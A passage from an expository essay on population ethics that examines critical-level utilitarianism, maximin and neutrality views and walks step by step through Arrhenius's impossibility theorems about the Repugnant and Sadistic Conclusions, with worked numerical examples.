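With *c* = 0, this is the total view. With *c* = 10, each person at welfare 1 lowers the population's value by 9, so making Z larger makes it worse. A one-unit gain counts equally at every welfare level, so the view has no bias towards the best off.

But adding a life worth living can make the world worse under critical-level utilitarianism, if that life falls below the critical level *c*. With *c* = 10, adding 100 people at 9 changes the value by −100, while adding one person at −20 changes it by −30, so it is better to add the one person, whose life is not worth living. The view also implies the stronger claim that a whole population of lives not worth living can be better than a whole population of lives worth living. In an example from Blackorby and colleagues, with a critical level of 30, one person at −30 is better than four people at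 10.

Arrhenius also objects with a case in which nobody has negative welfare. If the critical level is 10, ten people at 5 have a total value of −50, and a hundred people at 9 have a total value of −100. The theory therefore ranks the second population as worse. This is odd for a theory meant to balance the quality of lives against their quantity, since the second population has more people and all of them are better off than anyone in the first.

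It is also hard to say where the critical level should be. Broome observes that the theory makes it worth some sacrifice by existing people to create someone who would live just above the level, and to prevent the existence of someone who would live just below it. He thinks people would resist the first implication unless the level were a very good life, and the second if it were even a modestly good one, so no level avoids both objections.

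Blackorby and colleagues know about the Sadistic Conclusion and still defend positive critical levels, mainly because they think people whom a choice does not affect should be irrelevant to it. They adapt an example of Parfit's about a parent with a disabled child. If the parent spends extra resources on that child, the parent's welfare will be 6 and the child's 5. If the parent instead has a second child and spends the resources on that one, the parent will be at 6, the first child at 0 and the second at 6. On the total view, having the second child is better, by 12 to 11, which many people find wrong. On the average view, the answer depends on the welfare of Euclid, who is long dead. If his welfare was 4, helping the first child gives the higher average, 5 rather than 4. If it was −10, having the second child does, with an average of a half rather than a third. With any critical level above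 1, helping the first child is better, whatever Euclid's welfare was.

They report that, given a few basic assumptions, only critical-level rankings, some of which give extra weight to the badly off, make the existence of unaffected people irrelevant in this way. Such a ranking avoids the Repugnant Conclusion only if its critical level is positive, and a positive level implies the Sadistic Conclusion. They also describe a restricted version that avoids both conclusions, as they define them. It uses the critical-level formula when average welfare is above the critical level, ranks by the average when that is positive but no higher than the level, and ranks by the total otherwise. But this version makes the choice between the two children depend on Euclid again. With a critical level of 2, it is better to help the first child if Euclid's welfare was 10, and better to have the second if it was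 −14. The restricted version also still implies Arrhenius's form of the Sadistic Conclusion. Suppose the critical level is 10 and a thousand people are at 100. The average stays far above 10 whether one person at −20 or a hundred people at 9 are added, so the critical-level formula applies and adding the one person is still better.

A defender can say that the word "better" is misleading here. On the critical-level view, adding the person at −20 is bad, and adding the hundred people at 9 is worse. If adding one life at 9 does even a little harm, enough such lives would seem to do more harm than one miserable life. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2022), in *Revisiting variable-value population principles*, cite a proof by Franz and Spears that, under some further assumptions, avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion is equivalent to satisfying the Mere Addition Principle. So anyone who has already given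 up that principle, as Parfit did for lives barely worth living, may have little more to accept. Arrhenius mentions that the philosopher Erik Carlson also doubted whether the Sadistic Conclusion was unacceptable, and *The Repugnant, the Sadistic, and Two 'Despotic' Conclusions in Population Ethics* contains an argument that it may threaten critical-level views less than it appears to.

This defence works best when the critical level is low, so that the lives just below it are very poor. It is weaker if the level is 10 and a life at 9 is decent. Each person at 9 then counts −1 and a person in torment at −1,000 counts −1,010, so adding the person in torment is better than adding 1,011 people with decent lives. The defence is weaker still for Theory X′, which can rank adding a person in torment above adding people with lives as good as 90.

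### Maximin

Maximin ranks populations by the welfare of whoever is worst off:

V(X) = the lowest of w₁, w₂, …, wₙ

Maximin gives A a value of 100 and Z a value of 1, so it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. Arrhenius points out that it also avoids the Sadistic Conclusion and the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion, which says that an unequal population can be better than an equal population that is the same size and has higher average welfare.

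Maximin allows no trade-offs. It ranks 1,000 people at 10 above a population with 999 people at 100 and one at 9, because the lowest welfare in the first population is one unit higher. The ranking would be the same if the first population had a billion and one people at 10 and the second had a billion at 100 and one at 9. Some people think that the worst off should have priority. Arrhenius asks only that this priority have some limit, so that enough excellent lives can make up for one that is slightly worse than nothing, but under maximin no number of excellent lives is enough.

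Maximin also gives strange results for added lives. Adding one person at 50 to a world where everybody else is at 100 halves the world's value. But if somebody is already at −100, adding a million people at −99 makes the world no worse.

### Neutrality as equal goodness

All these formulas conflict with the intuition of neutrality described earlier. *Should We Value Population?* (Broome 2005) quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson's summary of it: "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Narveson argued that one history can be better than another only if it is better for someone, and that existing cannot be better for a person than never existing. If it were, never existing would be worse for that person, but someone who never exists has no welfare.

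The simplest way to turn this into a ranking is to say that a world with an extra happy person is exactly as good as the same world without that person. More generally, if everyone in X also lives in Y, and the extra people in Y have lives worth living, then Y is at least as good as X if and only if Y is at least as good for the people in X. This rules out the Repugnant Conclusion when the people in A also exist in Z, because they lose nearly all their welfare and the extra lives in Z don't make up for the loss.

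Broome's objection has the same form as the earlier argument about two climate policies, but it needs only one extra person. Suppose a fifth person could be added to a world of four, living at either 5 or 8. If both additions are neutral, meaning that each leaves the world equally good, then the two worlds of five are equally good. Yet the fifth person is better off in one of them and nobody is worse off. This argument is harder to resist than the one about climate policy because the same five people live in both worlds. If adding someone at 5 is neutral, adding them at 8 must be good, so any given world has at most one neutral level. The objection also counts against a kind of critical-level view that the Stanford Encyclopedia attributes to Kavka, on which lives worth living but below the critical level have no value either way.

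In his 1996 paper, Broome considers how people might keep the intuition. A couple could think it does not matter whether they have a child, but that if they do, they should give the child the life at 8 rather than the one at 5. That is sensible advice about choosing, but it does not yield a transitive ranking of the three outcomes. The economist Partha Dasgupta's theory can be made to give the same advice. On his account, what is better depends on which population is judging, and people outside that population can count for less. The couple first find the best option for each possible population, so having a child at 8 is chosen over having a child at 5. They then compare these best options from their own point of view. If outsiders count for nothing, having the child at 8 and having no child are equally good.

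Broome doubts that this relative kind of "better" means anything definite. Suppose two parents with one child are deciding whether to have another. If they do, the parents, the first child and the second child could have wellbeing levels of 4, 4, 6 and 1, or all four could be at 4. If outsiders count for nothing, the unequal outcome is better from the point of view of the existing three. But Dasgupta's procedure rules it out because the equal outcome has a higher total for all four. So this "better" does not tell the parents what they ought to do. It is not meant to measure the existing family's interests either, since outsiders can have some weight in Dasgupta's theory.

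Two other proposals keep some of the intuition. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the intuition of neutrality*, defends reading "neutral" as "incomparable" instead of "equally good", which avoids the contradiction because incomparability is not transitive. Broome, in *Climate Change and Population Ethics*, suggests that the intuition may partly be about people's moral responsibilities and not about which outcome is better.

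### Which principles each ranking breaks

| Ranking | Mere Addition Principle | Non-Anti-Egalitarianism Principle | Sadistic Conclusion | Something else it conflicts with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average view | broken | kept | implied | Adding people with negative welfare makes a world worse |
| Theory X′ | broken | kept | implied | Adding people with negative welfare makes a world worse |
| GV | kept | broken | avoided | The long dead should not affect how much two new lives count relative to each other |
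| Critical-level utilitarianism | broken | kept | implied | A larger population is better if everyone in it is better off |
| Maximin | broken | kept | avoided | Enough excellent lives can outweigh one slightly bad one |
| Neutrality as equal goodness | kept | left open | avoided | Transitivity, or the principle that a gain for one person at nobody's expense is an improvement |

Ng's proof explains why no complete and transitive ranking in the table keeps both of the first two principles. A result from Bossert and colleagues explains much of the next column. It concerns rankings that compare perfectly equal populations by taking how far everyone is above or below some fixed level and multiplying it by a number that never falls as the population grows. The average view, theory X′ and critical-level utilitarianism belong to this class. Bossert and colleagues prove that any ranking in the class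 that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion implies the Sadistic Conclusion, provided that it gives a few unusual lives less and less weight as more people at some common level are added. GV and maximin avoid this result because they do not meet that condition. GV always gives the best-off person full weight, and maximin ranks populations by the worst-off person alone, however many others there are.

Avoiding both conclusions does little by itself to recommend a ranking. Bossert and colleagues mention one that places every population of one person above every larger population and makes all other comparisons by total welfare. It avoids both conclusions as they define them, but it ranks one person in agony above ten billion people with wonderful lives.

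Each of these counterexamples refutes a particular formula, but together they cannot show that every other theory would fail. Someone can always propose another formula, as Sider did when Hudson thought he had ruled out every compromise. Sider ended his paper by suggesting that Theory X might be "just around the bend", and the search continues. *Population ethics with thresholds*, by Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, lists proposals from Hurka's in 1983 to several from the 2020s. To rule out every ranking at once, one has to start from conditions that any acceptable ranking must meet, as Arrhenius did in his theorem of 2000.

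## Arrhenius's theorem of 2000, step by step

Sider had hoped to find Theory X, but Arrhenius proved an impossibility theorem that covers every complete and transitive ranking of populations by welfare, including those nobody has proposed yet. No such ranking can satisfy three principles, which he named Dominance, the Addition Principle and the Minimal Non-Extreme Priority Principle, and also avoid the Repugnant, Sadistic and Anti-Egalitarian Conclusions.

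### The six conditions

For populations A and B, A ≽ B means A is at least as good as B, and A ≻ B means A is better than B. The population A ∪ B contains everyone in A and everyone in B. The number of people in A is n(A), and the welfare of person a is w(a).

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | If two populations are the same size and everyone in the first is better off than anyone in the second, the first is better | If n(A) = n(B) and w(a) > w(b) for all a in A and b in B, then A ≻ B |
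| Addition Principle | If it is bad to add some people who are all worse off than the existing people, it is at least as bad to add a greater number of people who are worse off still | If w(a) > w(b) > w(c) for all a in A, b in B and c in C, n(C) > n(B), and A ≻ A ∪ B, then A ∪ B ≽ A ∪ C |
| Minimal Non-Extreme Priority | For some number *n*, adding *n* people with very high welfare and one with slightly negative welfare is at least as good as adding *n* + 1 people with very low positive welfare | There is an *n* such that, if A is *n* very high lives, B is one slightly negative life and C is *n* + 1 very low positive lives, then A ∪ B ∪ D ≽ C ∪ D for every D |
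| No Repugnant Conclusion | Some perfectly equal population with very high welfare is such that no population with very low positive welfare is better | There is an equal A with very high welfare such that B ≻ A for no B with very low positive welfare |
| No Sadistic Conclusion | It is never better to add people with negative welfare than to add people with positive welfare | If everyone in A has positive welfare and everyone in B has negative welfare, then B ∪ C ≻ A ∪ C for no C |
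| No Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion | An unequal population is never better than an equal one of the same size with a higher average | If A is equal, B is unequal, n(A) = n(B), and the average of A is higher than that of B, then it is not the case that B ≻ A |

"Very high", "very low positive" and "slightly negative" have no exact boundaries. The proof requires only that there are lives of each kind and that at least four welfare levels count as very low but positive.

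Dominance resembles the Pareto principle in economics, under which a change is an improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. But Dominance also applies to populations that have no members in common. Avoiding the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion is a weaker condition than Ng's Non-Anti-Egalitarianism Principle, because the equal population only has to be no worse than the unequal one, not better.

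Minimal Non-Extreme Priority limits how much one slightly bad life can matter. The number *n* can be a billion or a trillion, as long as the same number works whatever population D the newcomers join. Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, describes a welfare scale on which neighbouring levels differ by about the benefit of eating a gram of chocolate. A person just below the neutral level on that scale may be only a few grams short of a life barely worth living. To reject the principle, one has to think that giving one person those few grams matters more than giving any number of other people excellent lives instead of lives barely worth living.

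The table does not include the Mere Addition Principle. Ng's proof depends on it, but Ng advised those who cannot accept the Repugnant Conclusion to give the principle up. Blackorby and colleagues would give it up too if they had to choose, and Parfit rejected it for lives barely worth living. A theorem that relied on the principle would do little to persuade the people who most want to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, so Arrhenius derives a contradiction without it.

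His condition about the Sadistic Conclusion demands less than the Mere Addition Principle. That principle says that adding people with positive welfare never makes a population worse, and its uncontroversial counterpart says that adding people with negative welfare always does. In a complete ranking, the two together imply that adding people with positive welfare is always better than adding people with negative welfare, so anyone who accepts both must reject the Sadistic Conclusion. The converse fails, because maximin avoids the Sadistic Conclusion but violates the Mere Addition Principle.

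### The populations in the proof

The proof uses eight groups of people, whose sizes are determined by three numbers, *p*, *q* and *m*. Four very low positive levels of welfare are labelled w₄ to w₁, from highest to lowest. The last column uses *p* = 10, *q* = 5 and *m* = 1,500, with very high welfare at 100, w₄ to w₁ at 4, 3, 2 and 1, and slightly negative welfare at −1.

| Group | Size | Welfare | In the example |
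|---|---|---|---|
| A | *p* | very high | 10 people at 100 |
| A′ | *q* | very high | 5 people at 100 |
| B | *q* + 1 | w₄ | 6 people at 4 |
| C | *m* + *q* | w₃ | 1,505 people at 3 |
| D | *m* + *p* + *q* | w₄ | 1,515 people at 4 |
| E | 1 | slightly negative | 1 person at −1 |
| F | *m* | w₁ | 1,500 people at 1 |
| G | *m* + *p* + *q* | w₂ | 1,515 people at 2 |

These letters are not Parfit's: B here is six people with poor lives.

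The number *m* must be large enough to bring two averages down:

- A ∪ C: (10 × 100 + 1,505 × 3) / 1,515 = 5,515 / 1,515 ≈ 3.64, which is below w₄ = 4.
- A ∪ A′ ∪ F: (15 × 100 + 1,500 × 1) / 1,515 = 3,000 / 1,515 ≈ 1.98, which is below w₂ = 2.

The first average is low enough once *m* exceeds 955, and the second once *m* exceeds 1,470.

### The first half: six people at 4 or 1,505 at 3

The first half shows that adding B to A is at least as good as adding C to A.

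1. A ≽ D, because the ranking avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. Ten people at 100 are at least as good as 1,515 people at 4.
2. D ≽ A ∪ C, because the ranking avoids the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion. The two populations are the same size, but D is perfectly equal and has an average of 4, while A ∪ C is unequal and has an average of about 3.64.
3. A ≽ A ∪ C, by transitivity from steps 1 and 2. Adding the 1,505 people at 3 does not make A better.
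4. A ∪ B ≽ A ∪ C, by the Addition Principle and step 3.

Arrhenius proves step 4 by contradiction, but the reasoning is easier to follow as two cases, with step 4 holding in both. If adding B, the six people at 4, makes A worse, the Addition Principle implies that adding C is at least as bad, because C contains more people than B and they are all worse off. If adding B does not make A worse, then A ∪ B is at least as good as A, which by step 3 is at least as good as A ∪ C.

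### The second half: the contradiction

5. A ∪ A′ ∪ F ≽ A ∪ A′ ∪ E, because the ranking avoids the Sadistic Conclusion. Given fifteen people at 100, adding 1,500 people at 1 is at least as good as adding one person at −1.
6. G ≽ A ∪ A′ ∪ F, because the ranking avoids the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion. G is the same size, perfectly equal, and has an average of 2 instead of about 1.98.
7. G ≽ A ∪ A′ ∪ E, by transitivity from steps 5 and 6.
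8. A ∪ A′ ∪ E ≽ A ∪ B, by Minimal Non-Extreme Priority. Given ten people at 100, adding five more at 100 and one at −1 is at least as good as adding six at 4.
9. A ∪ C ≻ G, by Dominance. Both populations contain 1,515 people. Everyone in A ∪ C is at 3 or above, and everyone in G is at 2.
10. A ∪ A′ ∪ E ≻ G, by transitivity from steps 8, 4 and 9. The full chain is A ∪ A′ ∪ E ≽ A ∪ B ≽ A ∪ C ≻ G.

Steps 7 and 10 contradict each other. By step 7, a population of 1,515 people at 2 is at least as good as a population of fifteen people at 100 and one at −1, but by step 10 the population of sixteen is better.

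Step 7 is close to the Repugnant Conclusion, so many readers will want to reject it immediately. It isn't an instance of that conclusion, because one of the sixteen people has a life slightly worse than nothing, so someone could in principle avoid the Repugnant Conclusion and still accept step 7. The first half and Minimal Non-Extreme Priority rule this out.

### Why the figures only illustrate the proof

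None of the six conditions implies that ten people at welfare 100 are at least as good as any number of people at welfare 4. A ranking avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, as the theorem defines it, if there is some perfectly equal population with very high welfare such that no population with very low positive welfare is better. That population might need ten billion members, and *p* is its size, whatever that turns out to be. Minimal Non-Extreme Priority likewise guarantees that some number of excellent lives makes up for one slightly bad one, and *q* is that number.

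Only then does one choose *m*. If very high welfare is *u*, the requirements on the two averages are:

- *m* > *p*(*u* − w₄) / (w₄ − w₃) − *q*
- *m* > (*p* + *q*)(*u* − w₂) / (w₂ − w₁)

With *p* at ten billion, *q* at one million and the welfare levels unchanged, any *m* above about 980 billion satisfies both. So nobody can avoid the result by objecting that the example's populations are too small, because *m* can always be larger. But the proof does assume that there is no upper limit on the size of a possible population.

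### Which condition each ranking fails

Every complete and transitive ranking violates at least one of the six conditions. On the total view, step 1 is false, because D has a total of 6,060 and A only 1,000. On the average view, step 5 is false, because adding the 1,500 people at 1 would reduce the average to 1.98, while adding the person at −1 would leave it at about 93.7. Step 5 is also false on Theory X′ and critical-level utilitarianism. Under maximin, step 8 is false, because the worst-off person in A ∪ A′ ∪ E is at −1 and the worst-off person in A ∪ B is at 4.

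Arrhenius (1999), in *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions*, tests similar conditions one at a time, using two rankings that nobody is likely to adopt. The first is maximax, which ranks populations by their best-off member. It makes A ∪ C better than D at step 2, because A ∪ C contains somebody at 100. The second is the Complete Indifference Principle, which ranks all populations as equally good and so makes step 9 false. Each ranking also violates exactly one of the six conditions of the 2000 theorem, as do the total view, the average view and maximin. Five of the conditions are therefore independent of the rest, meaning that dropping any one of them makes the others consistent.

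A more recent ranking may seem to contradict the theorem. Sakamoto (2025), in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, describes complete and transitive rankings that avoid both conclusions and never count a transfer from a richer to a poorer person as a change for the worse. They have the form

V(X) = *f*(*g*(w₁) + … + *g*(wₙ)) + (w₁ × … × wₙ)^(1/*n*)

where *f* and *g* increase with welfare but *f* never exceeds some limit. The second term is the geometric mean of everyone's welfare, and it drops to zero if anybody is at or below the neutral level.

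A simple version takes *g*(w) = w and *f*(x) = 1 − e^(−x), which never reaches 1. Ten people at 100 then have a value of about 101, and any number of people at 1 have a value below 2. But adding one person at −1 to the ten reduces the value from 101 to about 1, and adding more people at 100 can never raise it above 1. Adding six people at 4 instead would leave it at about 31. The ranking therefore violates Minimal Non-Extreme Priority for every *n*, as maximin does, and the theorem stands. Sakamoto points out that one added life at or below neutral can greatly reduce a population's value, and does not present the ranking as an acceptable solution.

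### The Addition Principle

The Addition Principle is the least familiar of the six conditions. Arrhenius supports it by observing that, as far as he knows, every ranking in the literature satisfies it. These rankings even satisfy a stronger version, on which the larger and worse-off addition is strictly worse. On the average view, for example, adding more people who are further below the average lowers it more.

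The theorem needs the Addition Principle, because a ranking can satisfy the other five conditions while violating it. One artificial ranking places every population in which everyone has at least 80 above every population in which somebody has less, and ranks populations within each class by total welfare. It avoids the Repugnant Conclusion because ten people at 100 are in the upper class, while people at 1 are in the lower class however many there are. But it violates the Addition Principle. Adding either six people at 4 or 1,505 people at 3 to A moves it to the lower class, where the totals are 1,024 and 5,515 respectively, so the outcome with more people added at a lower welfare level ranks higher.

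Hardly anyone would want such a ranking. It makes ten billion people at 100 better than any number of people at 1, but after adding one person at 79 to the ten billion, a large enough population at 1 is better. The condition on the Repugnant Conclusion is so weak that a ranking can satisfy it while giving this little protection against that conclusion. The Addition Principle makes up for some of that weakness.

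Barta (2022) attacks the first half of the proof at two points in *Some Potential Loopholes for Welfarist Axiology*. One is the claim in step 3 that adding the people in C does not make A better. He imagines an island with a small rich class and a large class of poor but slightly happy people. A flood drowns all the poor and leaves the rich unaffected. Barta thinks it unreasonable to say that the island is better off after the flood. But the flood cuts existing lives short, whereas step 3 compares a world where the people in C live their whole lives with one where they never exist.

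He also supports the objection with a calculation that equates a population's value with its total welfare, which turns step 3 into the false claim that 1,000 ≥ 5,515. But the proof is about rankings that avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, and the total view already fails at step 1, so the calculation does not reveal a gap in the proof.

The second target is the Addition Principle, which Barta would restrict to people with negative welfare. This restriction would block step 4. In his example, either two babies each live for two barely happy days, or one baby lives for one slightly happier day. He finds neither outcome obviously worse.

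But the principle applies only if adding the one baby would already be bad, so it does not imply that the two births are worse. Anyone who thinks it is never bad to add a happy life can accept the principle without giving anything up, and will reach step 4 through the second of its two cases. The restriction helps only someone who believes that adding six people at 4 makes A worse and that adding 1,505 people at 3 does less harm.

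An egalitarian could deny step 4 by giving enough weight to the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1. It is about 0.35 for A ∪ B and only 0.17 for A ∪ C, because almost everyone in A ∪ C is at the same level. But 1,505 people in A ∪ C are far worse off than the other ten, compared with only six such people in A ∪ B, so other egalitarians would find A ∪ C more troubling.

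### What the averages assume

Steps 2 and 6 compare average welfare, so Arrhenius assumes that welfare is measurable on at least an interval scale, like temperature in degrees Celsius. On such a scale the unit and the zero point are arbitrary, but the sizes of differences can be compared. If one doubles every number in the example and adds 50, w₄ becomes 58 and the average of A ∪ C becomes about 57.3, which is still lower.

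The neutral level is now at 50, and the person with slightly negative welfare is at 48. This is consistent, though 48 is a positive number. *Future Generations*, Arrhenius's dissertation of the same year, points out that "positive" and "negative" do not refer to the signs of numbers here, just as they do not in "a positive attitude" or "a negative answer."

An ordinal scale, which records only who is better off than whom, would not support step 2. Squaring the positive numbers keeps everyone in the same order but turns 100, 4 and 3 into 10,000, 16 and 9. The average of A ∪ C is then about 75, far above the 16 that everyone in D has. A larger *m* would bring the average down again, but if both sets of numbers described people's welfare equally well, there would be no fact about which population had the higher average.

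Averaging also assumes that no difference in welfare is infinitely greater than another. James Griffin found it plausible that fifty years at a very high level of well-being are better for a person than any number of years barely worth living. In *On Some Impossibility Theorems in Population Ethics*, Carlson (2015) uses such views against later theorems by Arrhenius, but they would also affect this one. If the gap between A's welfare and w₄ were infinitely larger than the gap between w₄ and w₃, no number of people at w₃ could bring the average of A ∪ C below w₄, so step 2 would never apply. Arrhenius grants in a footnote that his condition about equality might not cover such cases, and cites other work in which he argues that this does not solve the problem.

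### Where the proof needs completeness

Three of the six conditions are prohibitions. For example, if a ranking avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, there is some population A such that D is not better than A. Step 1 requires the stronger claim that A is at least as good as D, which follows only if the two are comparable. The same gap appears in steps 2, 5 and 6. Step 4 also requires completeness, since its two cases cover every possibility only if A and A ∪ B are comparable.

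If the ranking has gaps, "not worse than" need not be transitive, so steps 1 and 2 no longer lead to step 3. Arrhenius accepts that his proof fails without completeness. But he doubts that rejecting completeness is a good way to avoid the theorem, because the theorem is about welfarist rankings, and a welfarist who calls two populations incomparable must give a reason based on welfare.

The obvious reason to call populations incomparable would be that nobody can compare one person's welfare with another's. Arrhenius expects that this would make too many populations incomparable for the view to be plausible. Almost any policy that helps some people and harms others would have incomparable results. The view would also lead to the problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow found in the theory of voting and social choice. Arrow proved that, even when the population is fixed, no method of combining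 individuals' rankings into one social ranking meets a short list of mild conditions. Economists usually escape this result by allowing comparisons of welfare between people. Once those comparisons are allowed, Arrhenius sees no clear reason why a welfarist would call a population with excellent lives incomparable to one with lives barely worth living.

One possible answer is that, although how many people live and how well each of them lives are both facts about welfare, it might be impossible to weigh one precisely against the other, just as it can be impossible to rank two careers precisely. Later writers have developed theories of incomparability along these lines. Arrhenius thought the idea deserved further attention and might provide an escape, though he doubted it would.

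Even so, incomparability can be an unsatisfying way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. The dissertation describes a theory that avoids it by making some large population with very high welfare incomparable with every larger population with very low positive welfare. But on this theory, no population with very high welfare is at least as good as all those larger populations. Arrhenius therefore replaces the prohibition with a positive requirement, the Quality Condition, which requires some perfectly equal population with very high welfare to be at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare. Step 1 then no longer depends on completeness. In his 1999 theorem, he restates the other prohibitions in a similar way and does not assume completeness at any step.

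### Values other than welfare

The theorem may seem to be a problem only for people who think that nothing but welfare matters. One reason is that its proof assumes completeness, which means that any two populations can be compared. Suppose that liberty and welfare both matter, and that nobody can say how much of one makes up for a loss of the other. If one population has better welfare and another has better liberty, the two may well be incomparable.

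Alternatively, other values might undermine the conditions themselves, even if everything is comparable. Arrhenius's example concerns Dominance. If all the people who become better off are wrongdoers who do not deserve it, one might think the general rise in welfare makes things worse.

He replies to both by holding the other values equal, as he does when he defends ranking populations by welfare at all. The six conditions are still plausible for populations that are equally good in every other respect, and they still contradict one another.

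The dissertation examines more closely what it means to keep other things equal. Someone might find the Repugnant Conclusion less repugnant if the people with very high welfare all lived much the same life, while the huge population contained a great variety of cultures. But one can suppose that the two populations are equally diverse. A larger population need not be more diverse; Arrhenius remarks that it would not be absurd to think Canada is as culturally diverse as the United States.

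Desert complicates the condition that other things are equal. If everyone in both populations is a terrible sinner who deserves eternal torment, the two populations are equally deserving, so other things may seem equal. Yet someone who cares about desert could prefer the population with very low welfare, since its members are closer to getting what they deserve. Arrhenius answers that the populations must be equal in how well people's welfare fits what they deserve. If the people with excellent lives deserve them, and the people with poor lives deserve no better, desert gives no reason to prefer either population, and the Repugnant Conclusion is as hard to accept as before.

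The reply works only if one can hold the other values constant while the number of people changes. This is easy for liberty and diversity, but harder if every additional person adds something valuable besides their own welfare, because a larger population would then always have more of it. One could make up for this by giving the smaller population more of another value, such as liberty. Only someone who thought that nothing could make up for the difference could reject the comparison altogether.

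Arrhenius thinks pluralism makes the theorem more worrying. He argues that if the conditions on welfare are inconsistent even when everything else is equal, there is reason to doubt that any moral theory can fit all our considered beliefs.

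## Later theorems and the assumptions they keep

The 2000 theorem assumes a complete ranking, and two of its steps compare average welfare. Arrhenius has proved other theorems that require neither. They still assume that "at least as good as" is transitive, which a few philosophers deny. They also rely, some more directly than others, on the idea that any level of welfare can be reached from any other in a finite number of small steps.

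### A contradiction from four conditions

One of these theorems has only four conditions. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) describes it as a more compelling version of the mere addition paradox.

- **Quality:** some perfectly equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
- **Inequality Aversion:** take a high, a middle and a low level of welfare. For any number of people at the high level, there is a larger number at the low level such that it would be at least as good for all of them to be at the middle level.
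- **Egalitarian Dominance:** a perfectly equal population is better than another of the same size if everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other.
- **Dominance Addition:** making everyone in a population better off and adding people with positive welfare does not make it worse.

Suppose a ranking meets all four conditions. By Quality, some equal population A with very high welfare, say ten people at 100, is at least as good as any population with everyone at 3. Now raise the ten to 101 and add a large number of people at 1. By Dominance Addition, the result, A+, is not worse than A. If the added group is large enough, Inequality Aversion implies that a population of the same size as A+ with everyone at 2 is at least as good as A+. By Egalitarian Dominance, a population Z of that size with everyone at 3 is better still. Since A is at least as good as Z, and Z is better than A+,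 A is better than A+ by transitivity, which contradicts the earlier result that A+ is not worse than A.

The proof does not need completeness, because no step goes from "not worse than" to "at least as good as". Someone who thinks that A and Z are incomparable still has to give up the Quality condition, because A is then not at least as good as Z. Thomas uses a slightly stronger form of Dominance Addition, on which A+ is at least as good as A. Z is then better than A, which is the Repugnant Conclusion.

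The populations are much like Huemer's, but the argument no longer uses averages. On the total view, 990 people at 1 alongside the ten at 101 would be enough. Inequality Aversion requires only that some number be enough, so it makes sense even if nobody can say how much larger one gap in welfare is than another.

Familiar rankings show that the theorem needs every condition. The total view violates only Quality, and the average view violates only Dominance Addition. Maximax, which ranks populations by their best-off person's welfare, violates only Inequality Aversion. A ranking on which all populations are equally good violates only Egalitarian Dominance.

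Dominance Addition faces the same doubt as Huemer's argument, which is that a small gain for the original people may not make up for adding very many lives barely worth living. Arrhenius therefore looked for a theorem that does not assume Dominance Addition.

### The Very Repugnant Conclusion

Arrhenius also wanted a theorem that would trouble people who accept the Repugnant Conclusion, such as J. L. Mackie, R. M. Hare, Torbjörn Tännsjö and Jesper Ryberg, because they can reject Quality. So he turned to the Very Repugnant Conclusion: for any perfectly equal population with very high welfare, and any number of lives with very negative welfare, some population made up of those negative lives and lives barely worth living is better than the equal one.

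The total view implies the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Ten people at welfare level 100 have a total welfare of 1,000. A thousand people at −100 and 101,001 people at 1 have a total of 1,001. On the total view, the second population is therefore better, although nobody in it has a good life and a thousand people have horrible lives.

Arrhenius suggests that someone could accept the Repugnant Conclusion and reject the Very Repugnant Conclusion by giving suffering more weight than happiness. But counting each unit of suffering ten times as much isn't enough, because the same thousand people then subtract a million instead of 100,000, and 1,001,001 people at 1 make up the difference. To avoid the Very Repugnant Conclusion this way, one has to hold that no number of lives barely worth living can make up for certain amounts of suffering.

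An earlier theorem by Arrhenius, from 2003, shows how the terrible lives enter the argument. Thomas's version starts with ten people at 100, makes them slightly better off and adds an enormous number of people at 1. Next, a thousand of the added people fall to −100, while enough of the others rise to an excellent level to make up for it. Finally, everyone at an excellent level drops to 3 so that the many people still at 1 can rise to 3. If each change is at least as good as leaving things alone, the steps lead to a population with a thousand people in agony and none of the excellent lives that made up for it.

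That theorem still used Dominance Addition. The one Arrhenius published in 2011, usually called the sixth, replaces it and has these five conditions:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Egalitarian Dominance | As in the four-condition theorem |
| General Non-Extreme Priority | For any welfare level, there is a number *n* such that *n* people with very high welfare and one person at that level are at least as good as *n* people with very low positive welfare and one person slightly above that level, whoever else exists |
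| Non-Elitism | If one person is slightly above some level and enough others are below it, it is at least as good for all of them to be at that level, provided that any bystanders are no better off than the best off of these people and no worse off than the worst off |
| Weak Non-Sadism | There is some number of lives at some negative level such that adding any number of people with positive welfare is at least as good as adding those lives |
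| Weak Quality Addition | For any existing population, there is some number of excellent lives and some number of terrible ones such that adding the excellent lives is at least as good as adding the terrible lives and any number of lives barely worth living |

Weak Quality Addition requires slightly more than avoiding the Very Repugnant Conclusion, because it applies no matter who else already exists. None of the five conditions refers to sums or averages, and Arrhenius does not assume that all populations, or even all lives, are comparable with one another.

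Weak Non-Sadism is a much weaker condition than avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion, because the negative lives can be a trillion people in torment. Critical-level utilitarianism still violates it, since we can multiply both groups in the earlier example, one person in torment and 1,011 people at 9, by a trillion. A defender of critical levels who is willing to accept the Sadistic Conclusion for one miserable life must therefore accept it for any amount of misery.

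### Large trade-offs from many small ones

Non-Elitism and General Non-Extreme Priority each concern one person's slight loss. Arrhenius's lemmas apply them again and again until the losses are enormous.

For example, if ten worse-off people are always enough for Non-Elitism, then one person at 5 and ten at 1 are no better than eleven people at 4. If another ten people at 1 are added for each of those eleven, the same step leads to 121 people at 3, and repeating it leads to 1,331 people at 2. So a population with one person at 5 and 1,330 at 1 is no better than one of the same size with everyone at 2.

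Going from 100 down to 2 takes 98 rounds, after which the population has about 10¹⁰² people, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The proof requires only that this number be finite. The result is a form of Inequality Aversion, so Arrhenius can derive Inequality Aversion from a condition about slight losses, which is harder to reject.

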